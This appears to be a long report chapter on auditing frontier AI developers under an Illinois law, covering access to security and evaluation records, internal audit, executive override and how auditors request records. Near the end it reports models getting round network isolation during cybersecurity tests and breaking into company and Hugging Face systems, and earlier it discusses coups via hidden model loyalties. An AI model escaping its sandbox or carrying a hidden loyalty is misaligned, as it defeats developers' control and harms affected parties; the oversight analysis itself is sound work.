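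An auditor can check a lot about a safety test without reading its questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards if a model gets at least 20% of them right. The evaluators report 17 correct answers out of 90, or 18.9%, so Larkfield releases the model without the safeguards. A score sheet with the text of the questions blacked out would show that the evaluators had dropped ten questions. If the model got five of those right, its full score was 22%, above the threshold.

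Somebody independent has to read the dropped questions to decide whether the evaluators had good reason to drop them. This could be one vetted biologist who reads ten questions and reports to the lead auditor. Sometimes the auditor needs even less access. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR could make recommendations from the documentation without testing the model or seeing its weights. Its conclusions covered the methods, and other auditors who see only methods should also limit their conclusions to them.

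Confidentiality also matters when a security team investigates an employee. Suppose Larkfield suspects an engineer of copying weights. If word gets out, a guilty engineer may destroy evidence and an innocent one may lose his reputation. Witnesses may refuse to talk if they expect strangers to read their statements.

The auditor rarely needs the engineer's name. A register with case numbers, dates, the type of allegation and the outcome would show whether Security followed up its alerts and how long that took. The auditor can then read a few closed cases with the names removed. In a team of six, colleagues could probably identify the person anyway, so only one or two auditors should read the file. Larkfield can reasonably delay access to an open case, but it should agree on a date for reviewing the delay, because Security could otherwise keep a case from the auditor by leaving it open for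 years.

### Teams that already check other teams

Some managers would object to auditing safety and security staff because those staff are themselves a form of oversight. The evaluators check the training team's models, and the security team checks who can reach the weights. If outsiders must check both teams, somebody might have to check the outsiders, and so on without end. These specialists are also scarce, and an evaluator might spend a week explaining old tests to an auditor instead of testing the next model.

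The trouble with this argument is that the two teams carry out several of the duties that Illinois requires the framework to cover.

| Duty | What the team does itself | A failure that its records could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess dangerous capabilities | Evaluators choose the tests, run them and compare the scores with the thresholds | They tested an earlier version of the model |
| Protect unreleased weights | Security staff grant and remove access | An engineer's account still worked a month after she left |
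| Respond to critical safety incidents | Security staff decide which alerts to investigate | Someone marked a serious alert as false without opening it |
| Manage the risks of internal use | Safety and security staff monitor the company's own AI agents | The monitoring was off for a weekend while the agents kept working |

In each case, the team's own conduct determines whether the company complied. Training staff could be open with the auditor and still not know about the real alarm that was dismissed as false. Insiders can also misuse weights, and a security administrator often has more access than anyone else. Exempting the security team would therefore exclude some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

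The endless chain of checkers is less of a problem in practice because each layer needs to test only a sample of the work below it, and auditors in Illinois must disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Auditors can still make mistakes, but that isn't a reason to trust an unchecked team. A better objection is that audits take up staff time, though an auditor can reduce the burden by starting with existing records and scheduling interviews away from a major release.

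### The internal audit function

A developer's internal auditors report to the board and, unlike its safety evaluators, shouldn't run the controls they examine. Their head, often called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of work for the board to approve. Many AI developers haven't committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 12 developers 0% for involving internal audit. A developer that scored 0% might still have internal auditors whom its framework doesn't mention.

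Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function at an AI company.

| Staffing | Advantages | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house: employees do the work | They know the systems, can follow repairs over time and keep sensitive files inside the company | Outsiders may think that the company is marking its own homework; few people know both auditing and frontier AI |
| Shared: employees lead and bring in specialists | Specialists add expertise and credibility; the company can reserve its most sensitive files for employees | Both groups may do the same work, or each may leave a problem to the other |
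| Outsourced: an outside firm does most or all of the work | The company can start quickly with experienced auditors who look independent | More sensitive information leaves the company; the firm may know the systems poorly or also sell the company consultancy |

They favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists as needed. This seems sensible for a developer with closely guarded weights, but they argue mainly from other industries and have no results from AI companies that tried each arrangement. A company can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

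An in-house team creates a recruitment problem because the people who best understand a developer's safeguards are often those who built them. An engineer who moves from Security to internal audit could end up judging her own work, so she should wait before auditing controls she helped design. An outsourced team can have a similar conflict. If a firm runs Larkfield's internal audit, Larkfield should hire a different firm for the Illinois audit, because the same firm might have to judge its own earlier work.

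Internal auditors are checked too. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires an outside assessment of each internal audit function at least once every five years to examine whether it follows professional standards. A good result is a reason to take the function's work more seriously, but it doesn't show whether the company protected its model weights in a given month.

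An internal audit can also become outdated. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so three releases could come between one internal audit and the next. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance and other stable controls, with more frequent checks where models or threats change quickly. After an incident, internal auditors could carry out a rapid review in six to eight weeks, although it would give less assurance than a full audit.

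### When an outside auditor can rely on internal work

An outside auditor with 60 working days can't repeat everything that internal auditors did in a year. Financial auditors have a standard for this situation, ISA 610, from the same board that issued the rules for group audits. Before using internal auditors' work, the outside auditor has to judge whether they are objective, competent and systematic. The outside auditor then repeats some of their work, and does more of the audit directly where the risk is high or the conclusion requires a lot of judgement. ISA 610 concerns financial statements, but its conditions would suit a safety audit.

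The FDA makes a similar distinction when it uses other auditors' work. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, approved firms audit device makers against several countries' rules. The FDA helps oversee those firms and may accept their reports in place of a routine inspection. It doesn't accept an ordinary certificate for ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, because it doesn't oversee the auditor or know whether the audit covered the FDA's other requirements. A safety auditor should likewise read the internal audit report and its supporting papers, because a note that reads "weight security: satisfactory" leaves out what the internal auditors checked.

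Suppose Larkfield asks its internal auditors to start examining the weight store. They look at 60 of the 200 times it was opened that year and report that Security checked each of those 60 within a day. Security would no longer be the only unit with evidence about the weights, and its manager might argue that the outside auditor no longer needs to examine the team.

The outside auditor needs some of Security's original logs to test the internal auditors' report. If they wrongly passed six of the 60 openings and the outside auditor repeats 15 at random, the chance of missing all six mistakes is:

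**C(54, 15) ÷ C(60, 15) ≈ 16%**

Repeating 25 of them lowers the chance to about 3%. The outside auditor should also pick some of the other 140 openings, in case Security steered the internal auditors towards the tidier ones. The auditor can use the storage system's own log to help check whether there were really only 200.

Relying on the internal audit works best for frequent, factual checks like these. The outside auditor should do more of the work directly when judging whether Security was right to close a serious alert, because two careful people could read the same messages differently. The outside auditor also needs to do new work if the internal audit was done before the system changed, covered a different model, or left no records that someone else could follow.

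Larkfield has promised that its internal audit staff will check every year that a named officer can stop releases. If the outside auditor relied on internal audit's word that it had done this, there would be no independent evidence of the check. The auditor has to see the papers from the check and ask the officer what happened. Unlike internal audit work, the safety evaluators' reports are evidence of how the evaluators did their own job, so an outside auditor can't treat them as an independent check on the evaluators.

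### Telling a limit on records from an exemption

A limit on an auditor's access to a safety or security team's records is justified if it covers identifiable records, has a reason that applies to those records, and leaves the auditor enough independent evidence to judge every requirement the team carries out. If the auditor doesn't have that evidence, the limit is in effect an exemption.

Before accepting a limit on what it can examine, the auditor can draft the conclusion that the limit would allow. The auditor could report "Security checked 30 of the 30 openings we examined" as an audit finding. If the limit would let it write only "Security told us that it checks every opening," it would need more evidence than the team's own account before reporting that Larkfield complied.

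| Larkfield's request | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff hide the technical details in the list of weaknesses, and an auditor inspects a few full entries | Justified limit | The auditor can still see whether Security fixed the problems on time |
| Only a vetted biologist reads the hazardous test questions | Justified limit | Somebody independent can judge why the evaluators dropped them |
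| The file on an open investigation stays closed until an agreed date | Justified limit, for now | The auditor can examine the case later, and excludes it from the conclusion until then |
| Security answers written questions but shows no logs | Exemption | All the evidence is Security's own account |
| Safety Evaluation withholds anything that it labels "sensitive" | Exemption | The team decides what the auditor can see of its own work |

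If nobody can find a safe way to show the auditor a necessary record, the auditor has to narrow the conclusion. Gomez and colleagues likewise recommend that internal auditors in this situation offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects it.

Several reasonable limits can also add up to an exemption. A security team might remove names from its alerts, withhold all open cases and hide the technical details of the rest, and each request could sound fair on its own. But if only a list of dates remains, the auditor can't tell whether anybody investigated the alerts properly. The auditor should therefore apply the test again to all the limits on a team together, before fieldwork starts and whenever the company asks for another limit.

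## Whether executive offices and board committees can be exempt

The Illinois Act has no exemption for executives or directors, and an auditor can't write the report it requires without evidence about them. Auditors may therefore ask for a chief executive's own approvals, even if she is willing to share only the security team's logs.

Executives matter to the audit because they approve releases, grant exceptions, and set budgets and deadlines. Any of these decisions can undermine a control that works well lower in the company. Suppose Larkfield's evaluators need six weeks to test a model and the chief executive announces a launch in four. Nobody has broken a rule yet, but before then somebody will have to delay the launch, skip tests or ask for an exception. If the evaluators skip tests, an auditor who examined only their work might blame them and miss the deadline that led to it.

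Executives also feel the commercial pressure most directly. The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty for a developer's first violation at $1 million. If Larkfield would lose $3 million in sales by delaying a week to obey its framework, obeying would cost three times that maximum. Larkfield might still obey to protect its reputation, but its auditor shouldn't assume that it will.

### How financial auditors test for management override

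Financial auditors call this problem management override, in which senior managers bypass controls they are supposed to uphold. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, covers it. The latest revision of the standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), and national regulators are adapting it.

Management override of controls is hard to detect because the controls can look sound. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian guidance, lists ways managers do it, such as altering reports that would expose them and using shared logins to hide who did what. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 240* (2025), a New Zealand draft of the standard, explains that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else.

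Auditors therefore treat override as a risk in every company, even one whose managers seem honest. The *Exposure Draft* (2026) from IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, explains that override happens in unpredictable ways and requires the auditor to test for it "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of the risk. Including the same tests in every audit would help a safety auditor too, because asking to see the chief executive's exceptions wouldn't be an accusation, and her good reputation wouldn't be a reason to skip the request.

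The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, lists the same three tests as the international standard in its *Fraud Risk Resources*. Each test has a fairly close equivalent in a decision to release a model, though none was written for AI developers.

| Financial test | What the auditor looks for | Equivalent for a model release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examine journal entries and other adjustments | Late or unusual changes to the accounts | Waived tests, edited approvals and changed thresholds |
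| Review accounting estimates for bias | Judgements that keep favouring management | Risk estimates that keep favouring release |
| Examine significant unusual transactions | Deals without a convincing business reason | Releases that bypassed the normal procedure |

A journal entry is a line in the company's ledger. Under the Irish draft, auditors ask the staff who process the entries about unusual activity, get evidence that the set of entries is complete, and select entries made at the end of the period or after the books closed. The auditors also decide whether to test entries from the rest of the year.

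At Larkfield, the equivalent is the exception log. Suppose the release system numbers each exception and the numbers run to 43, but the Executive Office hands over only 41 exceptions. The auditor should ask about the missing two before reading the rest. The auditor should also get the change history of each release record from the system, because the final record might show only a normal approval even if an executive changed a model's status from "blocked" to "risk accepted" the night before launch.

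Exceptions granted shortly before a launch deserve special attention. Suppose Larkfield granted 40 exceptions last year, ten of them in the three days before a launch, and two of those ten broke the framework. An auditor who read ten of the 40 at random would miss both about 56% of the time. An auditor who read all ten late exceptions would find both, if they recognised the breaches. A few random exceptions from the other 30 are still worth reading, because an executive who knows that auditors concentrate on launch week can grant exceptions earlier. The Irish draft likewise requires some unpredictability in the choice of procedures.

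Financial auditors check managers' estimates by comparing last year's predictions with what happened. A safety auditor could do the same with the Executive Office's estimates of how often Larkfield's safeguards would miss a harmful request. If the safeguards did worse than predicted after all six of the year's releases, the pattern would be suspicious, because six independent errors, each equally likely in either direction, would all fall that way only once in 64 times. But the errors may not be independent. One flawed testing method could make all six estimates too low without anybody meaning to mislead, so the auditor would have to find out who chose the method and whether anyone rejected a less flattering one.

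The equivalent of an unusual transaction is a release outside the normal route. For example, Larkfield might have given an untested model to one large customer and called it a "research preview". The explanation may be innocent, such as a small trial that the framework allows. But the auditor would have reason to doubt that explanation if the preview had two million users, or if the label first appeared after the evaluators had objected.

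The analogy is weak because ISA 240 is about fraud, which involves deception, whereas an executive can override a safety control openly and for a good reason. Some frameworks may give executives that power. The auditor should therefore begin by checking whether the framework allows exceptions, who may grant them and what they must write down. An exception that meets those conditions complies with the framework, even if the auditor would have decided differently.

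Seniority should also affect how the auditor treats a small breach. According to the AUASB, auditors ordinarily treat even a minor fraud by senior management as material, because it raises doubts about the people responsible for the controls. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to describe "material deviations" but doesn't define the term. An auditor who applied the AUASB's reasoning might report that a chief executive secretly waived a minor test, but not that a junior evaluator forgot to run it.

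### Evidence about senior personnel in Illinois

The Illinois audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether lines of accountability are clear and whether the people in charge have enough authority and resources. The firm's examples of suitable controls include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by a board committee, and written procedures for escalating incidents.

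Designation is the easier half to check. Larkfield has promised to give a named officer the power to stop releases, so the auditor can ask for her appointment letter, her job description and the date she started. If the post was vacant from March to May and Larkfield released a model in April, the auditor should ask who had the power to stop it. The auditor can also ask engineers who can halt a launch. If three engineers give three different names, the appointment has had little effect in practice.

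Empowerment is about what happens when the officer disagrees with somebody important. The auditor could look for:

- each release she tried to stop or delay, and the outcome;
- her requests for staff and computing time, and the replies;
- who decides her pay and who can dismiss her;
- whether she can speak to the board without the chief executive's permission.

This evidence is ambiguous. An officer who objected to five launches and lost every time may have no real power, or she may have been too cautious while the framework gave the final decision to someone else. If she never objected, she might be timid, or she might have settled problems before they became disputes. A drill could help distinguish these cases. On a day agreed with the board, the officer orders a halt to a test release, and the auditor watches whether engineers obey her or call the chief executive first.

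Most of the evidence about her power is in her superiors' offices. Her own files show what she asked for, but the reasons for a refusal may be in the chief executive's. An auditor who could not examine the Executive Office would therefore struggle to assess empowerment, whatever the rest of the company disclosed.

### Whistleblower reports that accuse an officer or director

The Act requires large developers to share disclosures made through their anonymous channel, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a disclosure alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, this requirement does not apply to that person. The channel itself is outside the audit, but such a disclosure can still matter to the audit, for instance if an evaluator says the chief executive ordered her to delete a bad result.

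An auditor could check that the accused person was left out by comparing the list of reports that name an officer or director, the distribution list for each quarterly update, and the access permissions on the system that holds the cases. The permissions matter because a chief executive who is left off the distribution list may still be able to open the case file.

The rule leaves some gaps that a company would have to close itself. It doesn't stop an accused officer's deputy from receiving the report and telling her. It also doesn't specify who should investigate, so if Larkfield's general counsel runs the channel and an employee accuses him, his own staff could write the company's response. An accused executive who receives cases 1, 2 and 4 can guess that case 3 concerns her, so the updates should not number the cases consecutively.

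The auditor should ask the board for reports of this kind, because a request sent through the chief executive could reveal an accusation that must legally be kept from her. An accused executive also shouldn't decide which security protocols apply to the file. Financial auditors have a comparable duty. The Irish draft requires them to understand how managers and, where applicable, the board deal with allegations made through a whistleblower programme. The Australian guidance treats an allegation of fraud as suspected fraud as soon as the auditor learns of it, so the auditor has to look into it even though it may not be true.

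### What a narrower request would leave out

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders from reading much of what executives and directors write. Directors who expect an auditor to read every remark may stop asking naive questions or admitting that they are worried. Executives discuss prices, acquisitions and competitors in the same meetings as safety. Their files also contain records of salaries, medical leave and complaints about named colleagues.

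A request for "all board and executive communications" would collect all of this, and most of it would be useless to the auditor. The requirements usually call for something much smaller:

- the decision record for each release, with the test results and briefing papers that the decision-maker received;
- the exception log and its change history;
- the minutes of agenda items about the framework, a release, an incident or the safety budget.

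Suppose Larkfield's Board Safety Committee met six times and discussed 48 items, of which Larkfield judged 15 relevant to the audit. The auditor reads the minutes and papers for those 15, and gets the headings of all 48 to check Larkfield's selection. If Larkfield left out item 31, headed "Launch timetable", the auditor can ask a director to show the passage on the premises. The auditor does not see Larkfield's acquisition plans.

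Frank discussion needs less protection than it might seem, because the auditor rarely has to know which director said what. Comparing the evaluators' report with the paper the committee received is more useful. If the evaluators wrote "the monitor misses half of these attempts" and the committee read "monitoring continues to improve", the auditor can tell that the paper left out an important finding without seeing any record of the discussion.

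Personal data can usually stay closed to the auditor too, except where it shows incentives. The Australian guidance mentions managers who misstate results to increase their own pay. If Larkfield's executives get a bonus for launching by 30 June, the auditor needs to see that condition but not the amount.

Directors are also a source of evidence for auditors. Under the New Zealand draft, a board should consider whether managers might override controls. Under the Irish draft, auditors ask directors what they know about suspected fraud and weak controls, and what they did about it. A safety auditor could choose the five most serious warnings that staff wrote during the year and ask when each reached the committee. If two never did, Larkfield's system for informing the committee has failed, though the committee can hardly be blamed for ignoring them.

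The narrower request can miss an override that left no record. An executive may phone the launch manager and tell her to go ahead before the tests finish, and both may later say that the tests had finished. Interviewing them separately helps because auditors are supposed to investigate inconsistent answers, but the Australian guidance warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. An auditor with specific grounds for suspicion, such as a launch before the recorded approval, would be justified in requesting the relevant messages from that week.

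### Agency heads who can block an audit

US inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies in which they work. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to "all records" relating to their agency's programmes, but lets the heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice, prohibit a particular audit.

The statute lists the grounds. The Attorney General, for example, can stop an audit to protect undercover operations, confidential sources or sensitive information about continuing investigations. The Attorney General must give written reasons to the inspector general, and these also go to Congress, so the power can't be used without telling someone who has the authority to object.

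The words "all records" caused a separate dispute. From 2010, the FBI questioned whether the Justice Department's inspector general could see certain material from grand juries, wiretaps and consumer credit files, because other laws restricted its disclosure. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the inspector general could have such material for many reviews but not all. It reasoned that the general words "all records" did not override the other laws' specific restrictions.

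Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Inspectors general now have access despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions them and expressly limits their access. Department heads kept their power to prohibit audits because the provisions granting it do both.

An AI developer's lawyers could make the argument that succeeded in 2015. The Illinois auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but an executive might reply that a confidentiality agreement or the board's own rules on secrecy are more specific. The audit contract can prevent this by providing that no company policy limits the auditor's access unless the contract names the policy. (A contract can't set aside privacy statutes, and legal privilege needs separate treatment.)

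The listed grounds are also a useful model. If Larkfield's chief executive wants to withhold a record, the contract could require her to cite a ground from an agreed list, sign the refusal herself and send a copy to the board. The comparison with government has limits. Some company directors owe their seats to the chief executive, while members of Congress don't owe theirs to the Attorney General. The federal power also belongs to officials with public duties, and protecting a private company's launch date is a much weaker reason to withhold a record than protecting an undercover agent.

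### The 2019 Facebook order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has tried to make a technology company's leaders answer for compliance. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order from 2012. The new order, which a court approved in April 2020, lasts 20 years and has several layers:

- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties.
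- Compliance officers must certify separately. Only an independent privacy committee of the board can remove them.
- An independent outside assessor examines the programme every two years and reports to the committee each quarter. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The assessor has to gather and test evidence, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert.

The last condition addresses a weakness in the earlier order, under which an outside assessment took place on schedule but gave the public little warning. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and found them effective. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

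In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of failing to comply fully with the 2020 order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the independent assessor had found in the privacy programme. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court to stop the proceedings.

These are allegations, and the Messenger Kids claim concerned events before the new order took effect, so it is not evidence that the order failed. The assessor's findings are more informative. They suggest that quarterly certificates from the chief executive did not ensure the programme was free of serious weaknesses, and that an assessor with a duty to test could find some of them. One company under one order can't show which layer of oversight made the difference. Still, an auditor offered a signed certificate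 in place of access to the Executive Office has reason to decline, because an executive who signs one is reporting on her own company, even if having to sign gives her a motive to ask questions first.

The FTC could also enforce the order. If a developer copied the certificate into its framework, the certificate would carry no criminal penalty, although in Illinois a materially false statement about following the framework could lead to a civil penalty.

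### Leaders as a possible source of misuse

Most safety requirements guard against outsiders, careless staff or the models themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the leaders of AI companies are a danger too. They note that anyone seizing power has historically needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the helpers' work, so a small group, or even one person, might no longer need their consent.

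They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could command an AI workforce loyal to him alone. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people then use widely, including in government or the army. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. A company's leaders are well placed to do all three because they control the newest models before anybody else has seen them.

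The proposed checks include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits of models and training data for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against senior executives. Developers would also share information about their models' capabilities and give several independent groups access to those capabilities, so that access isn't limited to a small circle.

The argument concerns AI systems more capable and more widely trusted than those that existed when it was written, and no company leader has carried out such a plan. Executives would also need engineers to train a hidden loyalty, and those engineers might tell others, although AI systems may do more and more of that engineering. However likely such a plan is, a company can't show that its security holds against executives if the audit exempts them.

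A compliance audit would cover only part of this danger. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and a model committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A model that followed instructions to help the developer's chief executive seize power would be under human control, so it might fall outside both. A hidden loyalty is harder to classify, since the model might be evading the company's control on one person's behalf. Unless the developer promises more in its framework, an auditor might have no requirement against which to judge an executive's plan to seize power.

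The duty to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights is more useful, because it covers unauthorised transfers by "internal or external parties". But if the chief executive can authorise her own access, nothing she does with the weights is unauthorised. Larkfield could require a second approval from someone she can't dismiss. The auditor could then look for any time she, or an assistant using her account, opened the weight store or used a model without safeguards, and check who gave the second approval.

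### Who appoints the auditor and receives the report

The Illinois Act requires the "developer" to retain the auditor but doesn't say who acts for the developer. Its independence rules forbid fees that depend on the result, but they don't prevent a chief executive from choosing the auditor, agreeing on the budget and deciding not to rehire the firm the next year. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who hopes for another contract may hesitate to make a finding against that executive.

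Under the White House accord, an independent board committee receives the external auditor's reports. The National Law Review observes that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. It would be better if the committee also chose the auditor, set the fee and approved the scope. American law already gives the audit committees of listed companies this role for financial audits. Executives would still help with practical matters such as rooms and timetables.

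The committee should receive the auditor's draft no later than the executives do. Executives should be able to correct mistakes, but only in writing, and the auditor should keep both versions. Otherwise an executive can have "the chief executive waived the test" changed to "the test did not take place" without any director knowing. The committee should also approve redactions to findings about executives, since the developer has only 30 days to publish and an executive might call an embarrassing passage a trade secret.

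This arrangement fails when the audit covers the committee itself. If the auditor finds that directors ignored warnings, those directors shouldn't supervise how the finding is worded. The finding could go to independent directors who don't sit on the committee or, at a developer with a controlling nonprofit, to the nonprofit's board, provided the same people don't sit on both boards. The problem is harder at a company whose founder controls most of the votes, because he may be able to replace any director he disagrees with. Having a regulator approve the auditor, as in the Facebook order, would help, but the Illinois Act gives the state no such role.

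The committee could also appoint the auditor for three years and give written reasons if it ends the appointment early. The Act's requirement to retain an auditor annually probably allows this, as long as an audit takes place each year. A longer appointment makes it harder to punish the auditor for an unwelcome report, but also gives the auditor more time to grow comfortable with the people it examines.

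## Obtaining the records that a unit holds

Including a unit in the audit's scope doesn't guarantee that the auditor will get its records. A security team that agrees to be audited may still send 400 pages of policy and no logs, without meaning to obstruct. What the auditor receives depends partly on the order and wording of the requests, and early mistakes are hard to correct later in the audit.

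### Requesting the records

It is better for an auditor to ask for an inventory before asking for documents, because an auditor who doesn't yet know which records exist has to let the unit choose what to send. The inventory lists the systems in which the unit keeps records, who administers each one, which dates it covers, roughly how many entries it has, and how long the company keeps them. At Larkfield, Security's inventory might list the ticket system, the weight store's access log, the alert monitor, several chat channels and a shared folder of incident reviews. An inventory contains little sensitive information, so Security can send it before anyone has agreed on security protocols.

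The company should stop deleting records on the day the auditor asks for the inventory. Suppose Larkfield's chat system erases messages after 90 days. The auditor requests the inventory on 1 September, receives it on 22 September and only then asks for a hold. By then the system has erased three more weeks of messages from June. Since the auditor can't give orders to Larkfield's staff, the general counsel should issue the hold and confirm in writing that the administrators have switched off automatic deletion. The hold should also cover contractors and the laptops of employees who leave.

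The Illinois Act requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, and to keep whatever it redacts from published documents for five years. Section 10 doesn't require the developer to keep the logs and messages that an auditor would test, so the audit contract must require this. The contract can cover a wide range of records at first and fewer once the auditor has read the inventory, because storage costs money and privacy law may require the company to delete some personal data.

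Each request should name a requirement rather than a team. If the auditor asks for "Security's incident files", Security decides which files are its own and may leave out an alert that Infrastructure handled. A request for every record of an alert about a frontier model, in any system, between 1 January and 31 December covers both teams. Naming the requirement also explains why the auditor needs the records. But no single team owns such a request, so someone at the company has to pass it round and collect the answers.

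Before any files move, the auditor and the company agree how the auditor will read each class of record. When the files arrive, the auditor checks whether they are complete by comparing them with a source that the unit doesn't control. Suppose Safety Evaluation lists 90 test runs for the year. Infrastructure's billing records identify 50 jobs as safety tests, and 45 of those are on the list. If the billing records are a fair sample, the list contains 90% of the test runs, and the true total is about:

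**90 × 50 ÷ 45 = 100**

So about ten runs are missing, including the five that the auditor can already name. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same runs, for example because an engineer ran some tests on her own machine. Even then, the five named runs are a good reason to go back to the unit and ask for the missing records.

Most interviews work best after the auditor has read the records. An engineer asked "how do you handle alerts?" will probably describe the procedure. If the auditor asks why she closed alert 1,118 after 40 seconds, she has to talk about what she did. But a short conversation with the administrators is worth having early, since they often know about a system the inventory left out.

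### The four classes of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that internal auditors need into the four classes that Homewood and colleagues proposed for outside reviews. They discuss how sensitive each class is and what the auditor loses without it. Most of the examples in the table are theirs, while the reading methods are suggestions for a compliance audit.

| Class | Two examples | A workable way to read it | What the auditor loses without it |
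| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts; board minutes | Copies sent to the auditor, with unrelated agenda items removed | The ability to plan the audit and see who was responsible |
| Procedural | Incident-response procedures; evaluation methods | On screen in the company's own system, without downloads | Any view of the controls beyond the published policy |
| Operational | Incident records; walkthroughs with staff | In full, with codes in place of names | Evidence that staff used the controls |
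| Technical | System logs; model weights | Log searches that the auditor specifies and watches; the weights stay where they are | Direct evidence of how the systems behaved |

Gomez and colleagues call structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access, because much of it is nearly public already. That seems right for organisation charts but a little optimistic for board minutes, which can also record a planned acquisition.

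Technical information is at the other end of their scale, because someone who steals a model's weights can misuse the model. A compliance auditor will rarely need the weights, since the log of who opened them is usually enough.

The classes matter because a company may offer the first two freely and withhold the others. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had documented its procedures, but audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them, which an auditor with only the documents would have missed.

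One file can contain more than one class. An incident ticket is operational, but an engineer may have attached a diagram of the network that protects the weight store. The auditor and the company should restrict the diagram and leave the rest of the ticket open.

For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different people different levels of access, using a closed "clean room", or limiting how long and how quickly auditors can look things up.

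### What the Illinois access clause covers

The Illinois auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the auditor's obligations under the audit subsection, which include a detailed assessment of internal controls. That assessment covers how controls work on ordinary days, so the auditor needs records of routine work as well as records of suspected breaches. Because the materials must be "reasonably" necessary, the developer could fairly decline to copy a million near-identical log entries if the auditor can draw a sample on the premises.

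The clause doesn't specify who decides what is necessary or who must give access. The lead auditor has to sign the report and certify its results, which is a good argument for letting the auditor decide first what is necessary. Presumably the developer must give access, so an auditor who needs a parent company's or contractor's files should get a separate promise of access.

A bigger gap is that the clause refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to premises. The company's premises come up only as a place where the developer may require the auditor to read the materials. A developer's lawyer could argue that the auditor may read an engineer's tickets but has no right to question her or to watch the night shift handle an alert.

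The auditor has a reasonable argument for interviewing staff. The Act requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors ordinarily gather evidence by asking and observing as well as by reading. The auditor would also struggle to judge the "empowerment" of senior staff without talking to any of them. The argument for entering a data centre is weaker, because the auditor can often learn the same things from door records and access logs. Settling both points in the contract is easier, since it can list the roles the auditor may interview and the places the auditor may visit.

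The four grounds for security protocols are trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, and public safety. The protocols that the Act names, such as reading on the premises and limits on note-taking, are only examples, since they follow the words "including, but not limited to". The list of grounds has no such words, so it looks closed. It omits cost, embarrassment, legal privilege, personal data and promises to customers, although other laws may protect the last three.

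The grounds for restricting the auditor also differ slightly from the grounds for redacting the published report. A developer can impose a protocol to protect confidential business information, but the redaction clause covers only trade secrets, security, public safety and compliance with other laws. Larkfield could require the auditor to come on site to read its contract with an outside laboratory, but it could not redact a sentence about that contract unless the sentence revealed a trade secret.

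Restrictions on notes need care because the auditor must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and without any notes would have to do so from memory. One compromise is for the auditor to type notes on a company computer, in a folder that only the audit team can open. The company may check each note for secrets before it leaves the building, but may not edit it.

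### When a protocol becomes a refusal

Any of these protocols can be strict enough to amount to a refusal. Suppose the auditor can read 30 tickets only in a reading room, and each takes 40 minutes to read properly, for a total of 20 hours. If the company offers one four-hour session, the auditor can read six tickets, and the company has in effect refused the other 24. Five sessions would be inconvenient but adequate, if they all took place before the report was due.

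Besides limiting the hours, the company may admit the lead auditor but not the one team member who understands the logs, or it may choose which 30 tickets the auditors can read. An auditor can avoid some of these limits by agreeing with the company in writing, before the first session, on the hours, the readers and how the tickets are selected.

Outside investigators can have more material than they have time to review, as METR did at OpenAI in August 2026 when it investigated an incident from July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that several of OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

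Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit did the review, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The material was so extensive that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. (Mother Jones takes a dim view of OpenAI generally, and its parent organisation has sued the company.)

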